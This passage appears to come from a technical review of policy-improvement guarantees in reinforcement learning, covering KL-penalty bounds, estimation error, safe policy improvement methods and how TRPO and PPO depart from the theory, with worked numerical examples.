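Achiam and colleagues use the same bound to limit the damage from a trust-region update. Suppose the update maximises the surrogate subject to an average KL(π'‖π) of at most δ. The old policy is one of the options, so the predicted gain is at least zero, and the return falls by at most

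√(2δ) γε'/(1 − γ)².

This bound also holds for neural networks, but it limits the loss instead of guaranteeing improvement. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε' = 0.1, it allows a loss of 140, although returns cannot exceed 100 if rewards are between 0 and 1.

The average of KL(π‖π') can limit the error in the return, although Li and colleagues conclude that controlling only the average divergence is insufficient because all their bounds contain the maximum. In the robot's case, this average is about q, the same order as the error. The rapid growth that makes KL loose near a deterministic policy also makes the penalty large enough when the new policy enters a state that the old policy never visits.

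The general argument applies to undiscounted runs of T steps. Let D be the expected total KL(π‖π') along a run of the old policy, M the largest absolute advantage, and d and d' the old and new policies' state distributions at a given step.

1. The squared Hellinger distance between them, H² = Σₛ (√d'(s) − √d(s))², is at most D.
2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the surrogate's error at that step is at most H times the square root of Σₛ (√d'(s) + √d(s))² g(s)².
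3. Pinsker's inequality limits the average of g² under d to 2M²D. Since d' ≤ 2d + 2(√d' − √d)², its average under d' is at most 6M²D.
4. The square root in step 2 is therefore at most 4M√D, so the error is at most 4MD per step and 4TMD in total.

This bound does not use the maximum divergence across states, but M is still a maximum over advantages, and the constant is large. For an answer of 4,096 tokens with D = 0.01 and M = 1, the bound allows an error of 164, which is useless if the reward is at most 1.

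## What remains of the guarantee when values are estimated

When the Q-values are estimates, no choice of divergence rules out an update that lowers the return. But if we can bound the error in the estimates, we can still bound how much value an update loses.

### Errors in a mirror-descent step

Suppose every estimate Q̂(s, a) is within e of the true Q_π(s, a). A mirror-descent update based on Q̂ has a non-negative *estimated* gain in every state:

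Σₐ (π'(a|s) − π(a|s)) Q̂(s, a) ≥ 0.

The true gain differs from this by at most e times the sum of |π'(a|s) − π(a|s)|, which is 2e × TV and therefore at most 2e. By the performance difference lemma,

J(π') − J(π) ≥ −2e/(1 − γ).

Johnson and colleagues prove this for any Bregman divergence, and the same limit applies to the value of each state. Without a penalty, the loss can come arbitrarily close to that limit. This can happen with a single state and two actions, where the old policy always chooses the better action, which earns just under 2e more per step than the other. Errors of e in opposite directions can make the worse action appear better. The greedy update then switches to it and loses nearly 2e at every step.

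The proof discards the divergence terms, and with a KL penalty it pays to keep them. The estimated gain then equals the sum of the two KL divergences divided by η. By Pinsker's inequality each of them is at least 2TV², so in every state

true gain ≥ 4TV²/η − 2e × TV.

The right-hand side is never below −ηe²/4, which gives

J(π') − J(π) ≥ −ηe²/(4(1 − γ)).

With e = 0.1, η = 1 and γ = 0.9, an update can lose at most 0.025, whereas the general bound allows a loss of 2. The exact-value guarantee did not depend on the penalty, but with estimated values a smaller η reduces the risk.

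The inequality also implies that the true gain in a state cannot be negative if the policy moved by a TV distance of at least ηe/2 there, because errors of size e are too small to cause such a move on their own. In the example, this threshold is 0.05. An algorithm that restores the old action probabilities wherever the policy moved less than the threshold never lowers the value of any state, provided that e bounds the error.

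Losses can add up over many updates. For large enough steps, the argument behind the γᵏ convergence rate now gives

largest gap after the update ≤ γ × largest gap before it + 2e/(1 − γ),

so the policy may stay as much as 2e/(1 − γ)² below the optimum.

Making e small takes many samples. Johnson and colleagues assume a simulator that can start a run from any state and action. To reach accuracy x, their method needs a number of samples per state-action pair that grows like 1/((1 − γ)⁸x²). The best possible dependence on the discount factor is 1/(1 − γ)³. For a problem with only four state-action pairs, γ = 0.9, an accuracy of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the run lengths and sample sizes in their theorem give about 3 × 10¹⁵ simulated steps per pair.

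### Noise in the surrogate bound

The surrogate's predicted gain uses the same differences in action probability, so errors of at most e in Q change it by at most 2eD/(1 − γ), where D is the average TV over the states that the old policy visits. The lower bound becomes

J(π') − J(π) ≥ estimated gain − 2eD/(1 − γ) − penalty.

As the step gets smaller, the penalty shrinks quadratically, but the noise term shrinks only linearly, as the gain does. For a mixture, let Ā be the candidate's estimated policy advantage, D its average TV from the old policy and S the span of its expected advantage. If Ā is below 2eD, no mixing weight, however small, guarantees an improvement. Otherwise, Ā − 2eD replaces Ā in the formulas for safe policy iteration, and the guaranteed gain is (Ā − 2eD)²/(4γDS).

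For the fruit-picking robot's bad candidate, which walks and then idles, D = 1 and S = 10. Suppose we know both values and estimate Ā to be 8.

| Error bound e | Guaranteed gain, weight ignores noise | Guaranteed gain, weight allows for noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.78 | 1.78 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.44 |
| 4 | −1.78 | 0 (no update) |

If the algorithm sets the weight as though the values were exact, noise removes the guarantee once e exceeds Ā/(4D). Near the optimum, Ā shrinks towards zero but the sampling error stays the same, so late in training the noise always exceeds the gain unless the sample size grows.

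An algorithm that samples Ā directly doesn't need every Q-value to be accurate, but it may need many samples. If individual advantage samples have a standard deviation of 10 and Ā is 0.1, showing with 95% confidence that Ā is more than half its estimated value takes about 108,000 independent samples. These can't be the samples used to choose the candidate policy, because the update shifts probability toward actions that noise has made look good, so those samples overstate the candidate's advantage. For example, if ten actions are equally good and each estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is 1.54 too high on average.

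### How a KL penalty averages errors

Repeated KL updates have a further benefit. Each update multiplies the action probabilities by exp(ηQ̂) and rescales them, so after k + 1 updates the policy is

πₖ₊₁(a|s) ∝ π₀(a|s) exp(η[Q̂₀(s, a) + … + Q̂ₖ(s, a)]).

The penalised policy depends on the sum of all past estimates, whereas a greedy policy depends only on the latest one. Suppose one action is better than another by 1, and each estimate of the difference has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 5. A greedy update picks the worse action 42% of the time, however long training lasts. The sum of 100 estimates has the wrong sign only 2.3% of the time.

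Vieillard, Kozuno and colleagues (2020), in *Leverage the Average*, turned this into an error bound for value iteration, a method that improves its estimates by one step of lookahead per update instead of evaluating each policy fully:

Q̂ₖ₊₁(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × the average penalised value of the next state + eₖ₊₁(s, a).

The penalised value is the new policy's average Q̂ₖ minus KL(πₖ₊₁‖πₖ)/η, and eₖ₊₁ is the error of this one step. The argument below assumes a uniform initial policy.

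1. Let Uₖ be the sum of the estimates up to Q̂ₖ, and let Φₖ(s) = (1/η) ln Σₐ π₀(a|s) exp(ηUₖ(s, a)), which is a soft maximum of that sum. The penalised value in update k is exactly Φₖ − Φₖ₋₁.
2. Adding up k updates makes these differences telescope, so Uₖ = Q̂₀ + k·r + γ × the average of Φₖ₋₁ at the next state + (e₁ + … + eₖ). The errors enter only through their sum.
3. Comparing Φₖ₋₁ with what an optimal policy would collect shows that Uₖ is at least k times the optimal Q, up to the errors and a constant. Comparing it with the new policy shows that Uₖ is at most k times that policy's Q, again up to errors and a constant.
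4. Subtracting and dividing by k gives

largest gap in Q ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × largest |average of e₁, …, eₖ| + [4V + ln(number of actions)/η] / ((1 − γ)k),

where V bounds the size of the estimates.

The table compares the error terms for γ = 0.9 and errors of size 0.1, once convergence is complete or nearly so.

| Method | Error term | Errors always in the same direction | Random signs, 10,000 updates |
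|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate policy iteration, no penalty | 2e/(1 − γ)² | 20 | 20 |
| Value iteration, no penalty | 2γe/(1 − γ)² | 18 | 18 |
| Value iteration, KL penalty | 2/(1 − γ) × average error | 2 | about 0.02 |

With rewards between 0 and 1, returns cannot exceed 10, so the bounds without a penalty are uninformative here. The comparison with policy iteration is rough because e in policy iteration is the error in a complete evaluation of the policy, which is harder to keep small than the error of one lookahead step.

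In exchange, the penalised method converges more slowly. The second term of its bound falls like 1/k, while the corresponding term for unpenalised value iteration falls like γᵏ. With two actions and η = 1, the second term is about 4.5 after 100 updates and 0.045 after 10,000.

The averaging depends on the policy retaining the whole sum of past estimates, not on small steps, because the error term doesn't contain η. A network that only approximates each new policy adds errors that the theorem does not cover, and Vieillard and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks violate some of their assumptions. Errors also have to vary in sign to cancel. If a network overestimates the same action by the same amount at every update, averaging does not reduce the error. Adding an entropy bonus makes old estimates fade, so the policy averages over a limited number of recent updates.

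The bound limits how far the policy can be from the optimum after many updates, but it does not guarantee monotonic improvement. Each update still uses the latest value estimate, and error in that estimate can cause the update to lower the return.

### Cautious policy programming

Zhu and Matsubara (2020), in *Ensuring Monotonic Policy Improvement in Entropy-regularized Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, tried to restore a guarantee for each update by mixing the KL-penalised policy with the old one. Safe policy iteration requires knowing how far the candidate policy is from the old one and how much its expected advantage varies across states, and their idea is that the penalty already limits both. Zhu and colleagues developed the method into cautious policy programming a year later.

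Let σ be the coefficient of the KL penalty, τ that of the entropy bonus, β = 1/(σ + τ) and w = σ/(σ + τ). For rewards between −1 and 1 and error-free value iteration, a result by Kozuno and colleagues from 2019 bounds the KL divergence between consecutive policies, in every state, by 2C_K, where K is the number of updates and

C_K = β × (γᴷ⁻¹ + wγᴷ⁻² + … + wᴷ⁻¹).

Substituting this into the safe policy iteration bound gives the mixing weight

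α = (1 − γ)³Ā/(8γC_K), capped at 1,

and, when the cap does not apply, a guaranteed gain in J of (1 − γ)²Ā²/(16γC_K). Only Ā has to come from samples. (The bound of Metelli and colleagues would save one factor of 1 − γ, which allows a weight ten times as large at γ = 0.9.) With w = γ = 0.9, C_K rises to 3.9β at about the tenth update and falls to 0.003β by the hundredth, so the method starts cautiously and later adopts its candidates almost completely.

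That growing confidence depends on the values being exact. If each value-iteration step has an error of up to e, the limit on KL gains an extra term of 4βe(1 − γᴷ)/(1 − γ), which does not shrink as updates continue. With e = 0.1, the effective C_K at the hundredth update is about 2β, and the weight before capping is nearly 700 times smaller than with exact values. Zhu and colleagues set the term to zero, arguing that random errors cancel in the long run under a KL penalty. But cancellation over many updates doesn't guarantee that any particular one won't lose value. They also acknowledge that the limit on KL applies to the unmixed policies, and that using it for mixtures is heuristic.

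The new method did best on a small control task, swinging up a pendulum, where it reached the optimal solution in all 100 repetitions of 80 updates, with 500 steps per update. Safe policy iteration had to estimate the two quantities in its formula from the same limited data, which produced weights far too large and made the return fluctuate wildly. When the researchers replaced these quantities with worst-case values, the average weight was 0.0000017 and the policy hardly changed. In a five-by-five grid with dangerous squares, where exact calculation was possible, safe policy iteration was slightly steadier than the new method.

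For Atari video games, Zhu and colleagues dropped the factor (1 − γ)³/(2γ) because it made the weight vanishingly small. They also estimated advantages from stored data instead of from the states the old policy visited, and trained a network to imitate each mixture. No guarantee holds after these changes. The method came first or second in final score in all five games, with three random seeds per game. Its stability is less clear. The table measures drops in score between successive evaluations by the square root of the sum of their squares.

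| Game | Cautious policy programming | Same method without mixing | Munchausen DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 151 | 77 | 129 |
| Beam Rider | 460 | 220 | 220 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 249 | 292 | 202 |
| Seaquest | 622 | 449 | 2,149 |
| Space Invaders | 89 | 83 | 77 |

Munchausen DQN, a strong competitor with an implicit KL penalty, had by far the largest drops in Seaquest. The method with mixing had smaller drops, but mixing doesn't explain the difference, because the same method without mixing had even smaller ones. In four of the five games, drops were larger with mixing than without, perhaps partly because higher scores leave more room to fall. The results support mixing as a way to learn faster in difficult games, but not as a way to make improvement monotonic.

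### Testing a candidate on logged data

Another approach is to generate a candidate policy by any method and test it before use. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) let the user choose a minimum return and a failure probability δ. Their algorithm then outputs a policy whose return is below the minimum with probability at most δ. Setting the minimum to the old policy's return makes this a guarantee of improvement with confidence 1 − δ.

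The test needs a lower confidence bound on the return of a policy that nobody has run. The companion paper, *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015), supplies one. Methods of this family use importance sampling, which multiplies the return of each logged run by the product of the probability ratios π'(a|s)/π(a|s) along that run. On average, the weighted return equals the new policy's return, and this requires no model of the environment and no bound on Q errors.

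The weakness is variance. Suppose the old policy chooses between two actions with equal probability in every state and the new one chooses with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The average squared ratio is 1.64 per step, so the average squared weight of a run is 141 after 10 steps and about 55 billion after 50. Keeping the new policy close to the old one delays the problem. With probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, the average squared ratio is only 1.01 per step, but the average squared weight is still about 21,000 after 1,000 steps. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) cites a proof that the data requirements of such methods grow exponentially with the length of the run.

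Thomas and colleagues also run the test repeatedly to make a series of improvements. The original paper gave 2δ as the upper bound on the probability of accepting a bad policy in any of k rounds. Thomas corrected this bound to kδ in a 2017 erratum. With δ = 0.05, the corrected bound reaches 1 after 20 rounds and no longer guarantees anything. Keeping the total risk at 5% over those rounds requires δ = 0.0025 in each. The paper demonstrates the method on a four-by-four grid, a standard car-control task and a digital marketing problem with real data.

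### Copying the old policy where data are scarce

Laroche and colleagues avoid importance sampling by limiting where the policy may change. Their algorithm counts how often each state-action pair occurs in the data and builds a model of the environment from the observed rewards and transitions. It then runs policy iteration in the model, but any pair that occurs fewer than N times keeps its old probability. If the old policy takes three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the third occurs fewer than N times, the new policy still takes the third with probability 0.2 and gives the other 0.8 to whichever of the first two has the higher estimated value.

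The theorem states that, with probability 1 − δ, the return falls by no more than

4V/(1 − γ) × √((2/N) × ln(2 × states × actions × 2^states / δ)) − the improvement predicted by the model,

where V is the largest possible return. It assumes a finite number of states, a known old policy and data collected by that policy. Unlike an earlier guarantee by Petrik and colleagues, it doesn't require good coverage of every pair, since N is a setting of the algorithm.

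The theorem requires a very large N, though. Laroche and colleagues' main test is a five-by-five grid with four actions, γ = 0.95 and a largest return of 1. For δ = 0.05 and N = 20, one of the values they used, the formula allows a loss of about 128 before subtracting the predicted improvement. Even their less demanding formula for fully covered data requires about 8.2 million visits to each state-action pair to limit the loss to 0.1. The theorem therefore does not explain why the algorithm was safe in the experiments.

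The researchers repeated the grid experiment 100,000 times with random data sets and averaged the return over the worst 1% of repetitions. The old policy had a return of 0.4, and the best possible was 0.6. Planning in the model without the restriction improved the return on average but sometimes produced catastrophic policies, even from large data sets, because the old policy took some actions so rarely that the data contained only one or two examples of them. With the restriction, even the worst repetitions matched or exceeded the old policy's return, except with small N and data sets of ten runs, where they fell slightly below it. High-confidence policy improvement was also nearly safe but stayed further from the optimum.

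A looser version also lets the new policy lower the probability of rare actions. It lacks the theoretical guarantee, but it was safer and performed better in most of the experiments. A competent old policy tends to avoid bad actions, so an action that is rare in its data is probably worse than average. When a random policy collected the data, this advantage disappeared, and both versions were sometimes unsafe with N of 10 or less and at most 20 runs. The restriction also hurts performance when the old policy is poor. On randomly generated problems with a nearly random old policy, unrestricted planning did better with small data sets.

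*Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) replaces the all-or-nothing threshold with a limit on policy change that tightens as uncertainty grows. This follows the error calculation for a single update, where an error in Q does damage in proportion to the change in that action's probability. The new method is still provably safe and improved more than the original. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) estimates the old policy from the data, so it need not be known, and proves a guarantee relative to the true old policy. Using the estimate caused little loss of performance in the experiments.

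With a neural network, exact counts are unavailable because most states never occur twice. Laroche and colleagues replaced them with a measure of how close the logged states were to the current one, and tested this on a simulated helicopter with 10,000 to 30,000 logged transitions. Standard deep Q-learning performed worse on average than the old policy. The restricted version improved the average for every N of 1 or more, and the worst 10% of runs once N reached 8. The distance measure suited this task, where nearby positions and velocities behave alike, but it comes with no guarantee.

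## TRPO and PPO as approximations of the bound

The trust-region bound could in principle be used as an algorithm that repeatedly maximises the surrogate minus C times the largest KL(π‖π'), but C is so large that the policy would hardly move. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO) take much larger steps, for which the bound no longer guarantees improvement.

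### How small the guaranteed steps are

The penalty coefficient is C = 4γM/(1 − γ)², where M is the largest absolute advantage. Schulman and colleagues used γ = 0.99 in their TRPO experiments, which gives C = 39,600M. The predicted gain also grows with M and with 1/(1 − γ), so we have to compare the gain with the penalty to find the largest step that the bound guarantees will be an improvement.

1. Let K be the largest KL(π‖π') in any state. By Pinsker's inequality, the largest TV is at most √(K/2).
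2. The new policy's expected advantage in a state is at most 2M times the TV there, so the predicted gain is at most M√(2K)/(1 − γ).
3. The penalty is 4γMK/(1 − γ)².
4. The gain can exceed the penalty only if K < (1 − γ)²/(8γ²).

M cancels, so rescaling the rewards doesn't help. For γ = 0.99 the limit is 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, while TRPO allowed an average KL of 0.01, almost 800 times as much. Using the full Pinsker inequality halves C and raises the limit to 5.1 × 10⁻⁵, but TRPO's value is still about 200 times larger.

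KL grows with the square of the distance, so the gap in step length is smaller than the gap in KL. If a policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, a KL of 0.01 allows it to raise one of them from 0.5 to 0.57, while the certified limit allows only 0.5025, a step 28 times shorter. The guaranteed gain is zero at that limit and largest at half the distance, where the step is 56 times shorter. TRPO learned to control a simulated hopping robot in 200 updates of a million simulated steps each. With updates 56 times shorter, covering the same distance in a straight line would take about 11,000 updates and 11 billion simulated steps.

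Even this is optimistic, because it assumes the predicted gain is the largest possible for the given TV in every state the old policy visits. If the gain is a tenth of that, the limit on KL is 100 times smaller.

### How TRPO computes an update

TRPO replaces the penalty with a constraint. It maximises the surrogate subject to

the average of KL(π(·|s)‖π'(·|s)) ≤ δ, with s drawn from the old policy's runs.

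It solves this problem approximately, in four steps.

1. Run the old policy and estimate Q for the sampled actions. In the "single path" version, the estimate is the discounted sum of the rewards that followed. The "vine" version returns to selected states, tries several actions from each and runs the policy onward. Reusing the same random numbers for each action makes the comparison less noisy. The vine version needs many more simulated steps and a simulator that can be reset to any state.
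2. Near the old policy, approximate the predicted gain by v·x and the average KL by ½xᵀFx. Here x is the change in the network's parameters, v is the gradient of the surrogate, and F, the Fisher information matrix, contains the second derivatives of the average KL.
3. The best step under these approximations is x = √(2δ/(vᵀF⁻¹v)) F⁻¹v. For a network with thousands of parameters, F is expensive to store and invert. The conjugate gradient method finds F⁻¹v approximately, using only products of F with vectors. Schulman and colleagues found ten iterations sufficient. By calculating these products on a tenth of the data, they kept the extra cost to about that of one more gradient.
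4. Try the full step, then shorten it repeatedly until the surrogate has improved and the average KL is within δ. Without this line search, the algorithm occasionally took large steps that ruined the policy.

### What the replacements cost

Schulman and colleagues chose a constraint because the theoretical penalty was too large and no smaller coefficient worked reliably. With a fixed penalty coefficient, the step shrinks as the gradient does, so the policy changes more slowly near an optimum. The constraint loses this useful property, because the formula in step 3 always uses the whole allowance δ, however little there is to gain.

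The two-choice task from the section on the lower bound shows the effect. The reward is 0 for the sequence 00, 1 for 01 or 10, and −10 for 11, and the policy chooses 1 with the same probability q each time. The return is 2q − 12q², which is highest at q = 0.083. Suppose the old policy has q = 0.08 and the advantages are exact. The surrogate still increases slightly with q, so with δ = 0.01 TRPO moves to q = 0.118. The line search accepts the step because the surrogate has risen by 0.003 and the KL is only 0.008, but the true return falls from 0.083 to 0.069. The KL is the same in every state here, so its average equals its maximum, and the fall is due to the constraint alone.

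A separate constraint for every state would be impractical, so TRPO limits only the average KL. This introduces a second gap, because the average can stay small even when the policy changes a lot in a rarely visited state.

Sampling adds a third approximation. Schulman and colleagues leave estimation error out of their analysis, noting that Kakade and Langford's treatment of it would carry over. However, this error can exceed the gain from an update.

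The approximations in steps 2 and 3 weaken the improvement guarantee the least. Any increase in the lower bound guarantees improvement, so a rough search direction would be acceptable if the line search tested that bound, but TRPO's line search tests the surrogate and the average KL instead.

A trust-region step can still lower the return, but the result of Achiam and colleagues from an earlier section limits the loss to at most √(2δ)γε'/(1 − γ)², where ε' is the new policy's largest absolute expected advantage in any state. They state the bound with KL(π'‖π), but by Pinsker's inequality it also holds for the reverse order, which TRPO uses. They conclude that the choice of trust region, until then a heuristic, is principled.

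At TRPO's settings, δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound of Achiam and colleagues allows a loss of 1,400ε'. The performance difference lemma alone shows that no policy can lose more than ε'/(1 − γ), or 100ε', however far it is from the old one. Their bound is tighter than this only when δ is below 5.1 × 10⁻⁵, so it justifies very small trust regions but not the ones in use.

### TRPO's original experiments

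Schulman and colleagues tested TRPO on a cart-pole balancing task and three simulated robots: a swimmer, a hopper and a two-legged walker. The robots' policies were neural networks with between 364 and 8,206 parameters. Learning curves averaged over five runs showed that both versions of TRPO solved all four tasks.

The most informative comparison was with the natural policy gradient, which moves in the same direction as TRPO but uses a fixed penalty coefficient instead of a constraint. The researchers tried step sizes a factor of three apart and kept the best. The natural policy gradient did well on cart-pole and the swimmer, but never learned to move the hopper or the walker forward. This result favours the constraint, although the theorem prescribes a penalty.

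"Trust Region Policy Optimization" could test the maximum KL constraint only on cart-pole, with a linear policy of six parameters. The policy learned somewhat more slowly than under the average KL constraint, and the paper concluded that the two constraints have similar effects. This is weak evidence that the same holds for networks with thousands of parameters, where there are more rare states and one parameter change affects many of them.

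On seven Atari games, single-path TRPO with a 33,500-parameter network scored higher than deep Q-learning in four and lower in three. In Breakout, it scored 10.8 and deep Q-learning scored 168. A method that combined tree search with supervised learning beat both the single-path and vine versions of TRPO in every game, though only by 0.1 in Pong. The researchers ran each version of TRPO once per game and warned that scores vary substantially between runs. The vine version scored 7,733 in Q*bert and the single-path version scored 1,974, but with one run of each, the gap may reflect variation between runs rather than a difference between the methods.

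The abstract of "Trust Region Policy Optimization" states that TRPO "tends to give monotonic improvement". The published learning curves are weak evidence for this because they average five runs, and an average can rise steadily while individual runs lose value at some updates.

### PPO's clipped objective

TRPO is complicated to implement, and it doesn't work with networks that contain noise such as dropout or that share parameters between the policy and the value function. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) replaced the constraint with a change to the objective, which ordinary gradient ascent can maximise. PPO collects a batch of data and makes several passes over it, taking a gradient step on each small portion.

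Let ρ = π'(a|s)/π(a|s) be the probability ratio of a sampled action and A its estimated advantage. The clipped objective is the average over samples of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − c, 1 + c) × A),

where clip moves any ratio outside the range to its nearest end. The width c, which most papers write as ε, is typically 0.2. What each sample contributes depends on the sign of its advantage:

| Advantage | ρ below 0.8 | ρ from 0.8 to 1.2 | ρ above 1.2 |
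|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | ρA; gradient raises ρ | ρA; gradient raises ρ | 1.2A; no gradient |
| Negative | 0.8A; no gradient | ρA; gradient lowers ρ | ρA; gradient lowers ρ |

Suppose an action has an advantage of 2 and its ratio has risen to 1.5. The unclipped term is 3, and the clipped term, which caps the ratio at 1.2, is 2.4. PPO uses the smaller term, 2.4, so raising the ratio further would not increase the objective. If the advantage is −2, the terms are −3 and −2.4. PPO then uses the unclipped term, −3, and its gradient pushes the ratio back down. Clipping therefore ignores a change in the ratio only when that change would improve the objective.

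The clipped objective takes a minimum, so it never exceeds the surrogate, and Schulman and colleagues call it a pessimistic bound. It is a lower bound on the surrogate, not on the return. When all the ratios are within the clipping range, it equals the surrogate and has the same error.

### PPO with a KL penalty

The PPO paper also describes a version that subtracts β times the average KL(π‖π'). After each update, the algorithm halves β if the KL is less than a target divided by 1.5 and doubles it if the KL is more than 1.5 times the target. The new β takes effect at the next update, so a single update can still overshoot the target.

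Schulman and colleagues compared the objectives on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs of a million steps on each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1.

| Objective | Settings tested | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No clipping or penalty | – | −0.39 |
| Clipping | c = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.76, 0.82, 0.70 |
| Adaptive KL penalty | target 0.003, 0.01, 0.03 | 0.68, 0.74, 0.71 |
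| Fixed KL penalty | β = 0.3, 1, 3, 10 | 0.62, 0.71, 0.72, 0.69 |

Some limit on the update was clearly necessary at these settings. The differences between the methods are small by comparison, and the table has no error bars. The best adaptive penalty scored slightly higher than the best fixed one, which counts against the suggestion in the mirror learning paper that this version of PPO performs poorly because the coefficient is rescaled.

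The coefficients are also far below the theoretical one. This objective leaves out the factor 1/(1 − γ), so the equivalent of C at γ = 0.99 is 396 × M. If the algorithm rescales advantages to a standard deviation of 1, as PPO implementations commonly do, M is at least 1, so the equivalent of C is at least 396, compared with 3 for the best fixed coefficient.

PPO with clipping also beat TRPO and several other methods on almost all the robot tasks. In a comparison on 49 Atari games, PPO won 30 by average reward over the whole of training, ACER won 18 and A2C, a simpler method, won one. By average reward over the last 100 episodes, ACER won 28 and PPO 19. PPO therefore learned faster, but ACER finished ahead more often. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), which describes PPO as the default for large-scale applications, reports only PPO's 30 wins.

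### Why clipping does not bound the divergence

Clipping removes the incentive to move a ratio out of the range, but does not prevent the move. Suppose a state has two actions that are equally likely under the old policy, with advantages of 1 and −1, and the range is 0.8 to 1.2. When the better action's probability reaches 0.6, its ratio is 1.2 and the other action's is 0.8, so both are at the limits. The clipped objective is the same for every probability from 0.6 up, so even an exact maximiser could choose a probability of 1.

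Gradient ascent can overshoot in the same way. All the ratios equal 1 at the start of an update, so the first step follows the gradient of the unclipped surrogate. If a single log-odds parameter controls the policy and the learning rate is 4, this step raises the probability of the better action from 0.5 to 0.88, a ratio of 1.76. Neither sample then has a gradient, so the policy stays there. A KL penalty with β = 1 would pull it back. *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024) identifies this lack of a corrective gradient as PPO's basic flaw and the reason PPO needs extra measures such as adaptive learning rates and early stopping.

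Samples also influence one another because they share the network's parameters. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) shows that a ratio already out of range moves further out if the gradient from the remaining samples pushes it outwards. This can happen when different samples have similar gradients. Momentum makes it more likely, because the optimiser keeps applying gradients from before the ratio left the range.

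To fix this, the paper replaces the flat part of the objective outside the clipping range with one that slopes the other way, so the gradient pushes the ratio back. It also makes clipping depend on the KL divergence at each state instead of on the ratio. The strength of the reversed slope is a tuning parameter, so in practice the step size still has to be found by experiment.

PPO also calculates ratios only for actions it has sampled, so it can miss large changes in the probabilities of other actions. Suppose the old policy chooses three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the batch contains only the first. A new policy with probabilities 0.5, 0.001 and 0.499 has a ratio of exactly 1 on that sample, but KL(π‖π') is 2.2. *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022) cites earlier work showing that ratios can grow without bound under clipping, and that the KL can exceed its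 limit even when the ratios are bounded.

*Trust Region-Guided Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) notes that the divergence would be bounded if the ratio of every action in every state stayed within the range. The ratios average to 1 under the old policy, so with c = 0.2, KL(π‖π') is largest when half the probability has a ratio of 0.8 and half has 1.2. The KL is then 0.020, about 1,600 times the limit derived above, so the bound would not guarantee improvement even if clipping kept every ratio within the range. For the TV form of the bound to guarantee improvement, c would have to be below about 0.01.

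The converse does not hold, because a small KL allows large ratios for rare actions. An action with probability 0.5 can rise to 0.6 before clipping takes effect, which gives a KL of 0.020, while an action with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, which gives a KL of 0.0002. Measured by KL, clipping is therefore over 100 times stricter for the rare action. The same paper argues that this hampers exploration, and it widens the clipping range for rare actions as far as a KL limit permits.

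### Does the theory explain the results?

PPO and TRPO could still work for the reasons that motivated them if, in practice, the surrogate predicts the return and each new policy stays close to the previous one. Two studies by overlapping groups of researchers tested both conditions on simulated robots.

*A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) compared gradient estimates from about 2,000 samples, the number implementations typically use, with a near-exact gradient from ten million samples. The correlation was weak, weakened further as training progressed, and was sometimes zero or negative. The value networks fitted their training targets well but were off by about 50% on one task.

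They also plotted the surrogate and the true return along the direction of each update. The two agreed early in training, but later a step that raised the surrogate often lowered the return. With several orders of magnitude more samples, they agreed much better for TRPO, which suggests that noise was its main problem. For PPO on a simulated humanoid, the step still lowered the return, so better estimates alone would not have fixed the problem. The policies nevertheless kept improving during training, so their improvement did not depend on a guarantee that holds at every update.

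*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) measured how far the policies moved. In PPO, the largest ratio consistently exceeded the clip range, but with tuned settings the average KL stayed near or below TRPO's limit, which was 0.07 on this task. Results were similar on states held out from the update. Those states came from the same policy, so the result shows that the limit carries over to new samples, but it doesn't show whether the limit holds on states that the policy never visits.

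They then asked why PPO scores higher than TRPO. The standard PPO code contains nine additions that the paper barely describes or omits, such as rescaling rewards, normalising observations and lowering the learning rate during training. The researchers trained both algorithms with and without additions of this kind, using at least 80 runs for each average:

| Algorithm | Walker | Hopper | Humanoid |
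|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, with additions | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO, without | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO, with additions | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO, without | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| PPO, with additions but no clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

On every task, the largest effect of the additions exceeded the largest effect of switching algorithms. But with the additions, PPO did better on the walker and TRPO did better on the humanoid, and in both cases the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. These results don't fully support the stronger claim by Engstrom and colleagues that the choice of algorithm seems to have no significant effect when both algorithms have the additions or both lack them. The results do contradict the view that clipping makes PPO superior to TRPO.

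When Engstrom and colleagues removed clipping from PPO, it did about as well as standard PPO on the humanoid task and somewhat worse on the other two. In the original PPO paper, removing clipping had hurt performance severely. Learning rates probably explain the difference. The original comparison kept the learning rate fixed, while Engstrom and colleagues searched for the best one with and without clipping, and the policy learning rates they chose were 5 to 7.5 times lower without it. Small gradient steps can keep the policy close to the old one even without clipping.

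Tuning TRPO for performance also moved it further from the theory, because their search selected KL limits between 0.04 and 0.13, which are 3,000 to 10,000 times the limit that the bound allows.

*The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* compares the algorithms without tuning, on four robot tasks with three runs each. PPO did best on three of the tasks. TRPO kept the most constant KL between successive policies, and PPO's was similar. A2C and REINFORCE, two simpler methods that don't limit how far the policy changes, had a KL orders of magnitude lower. They take only one gradient step per batch of data, whereas PPO takes many. On this evidence, a trust region is useful in practice because it lets an algorithm move the policy further on the same data without collapsing.

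### PPO as a case of mirror learning

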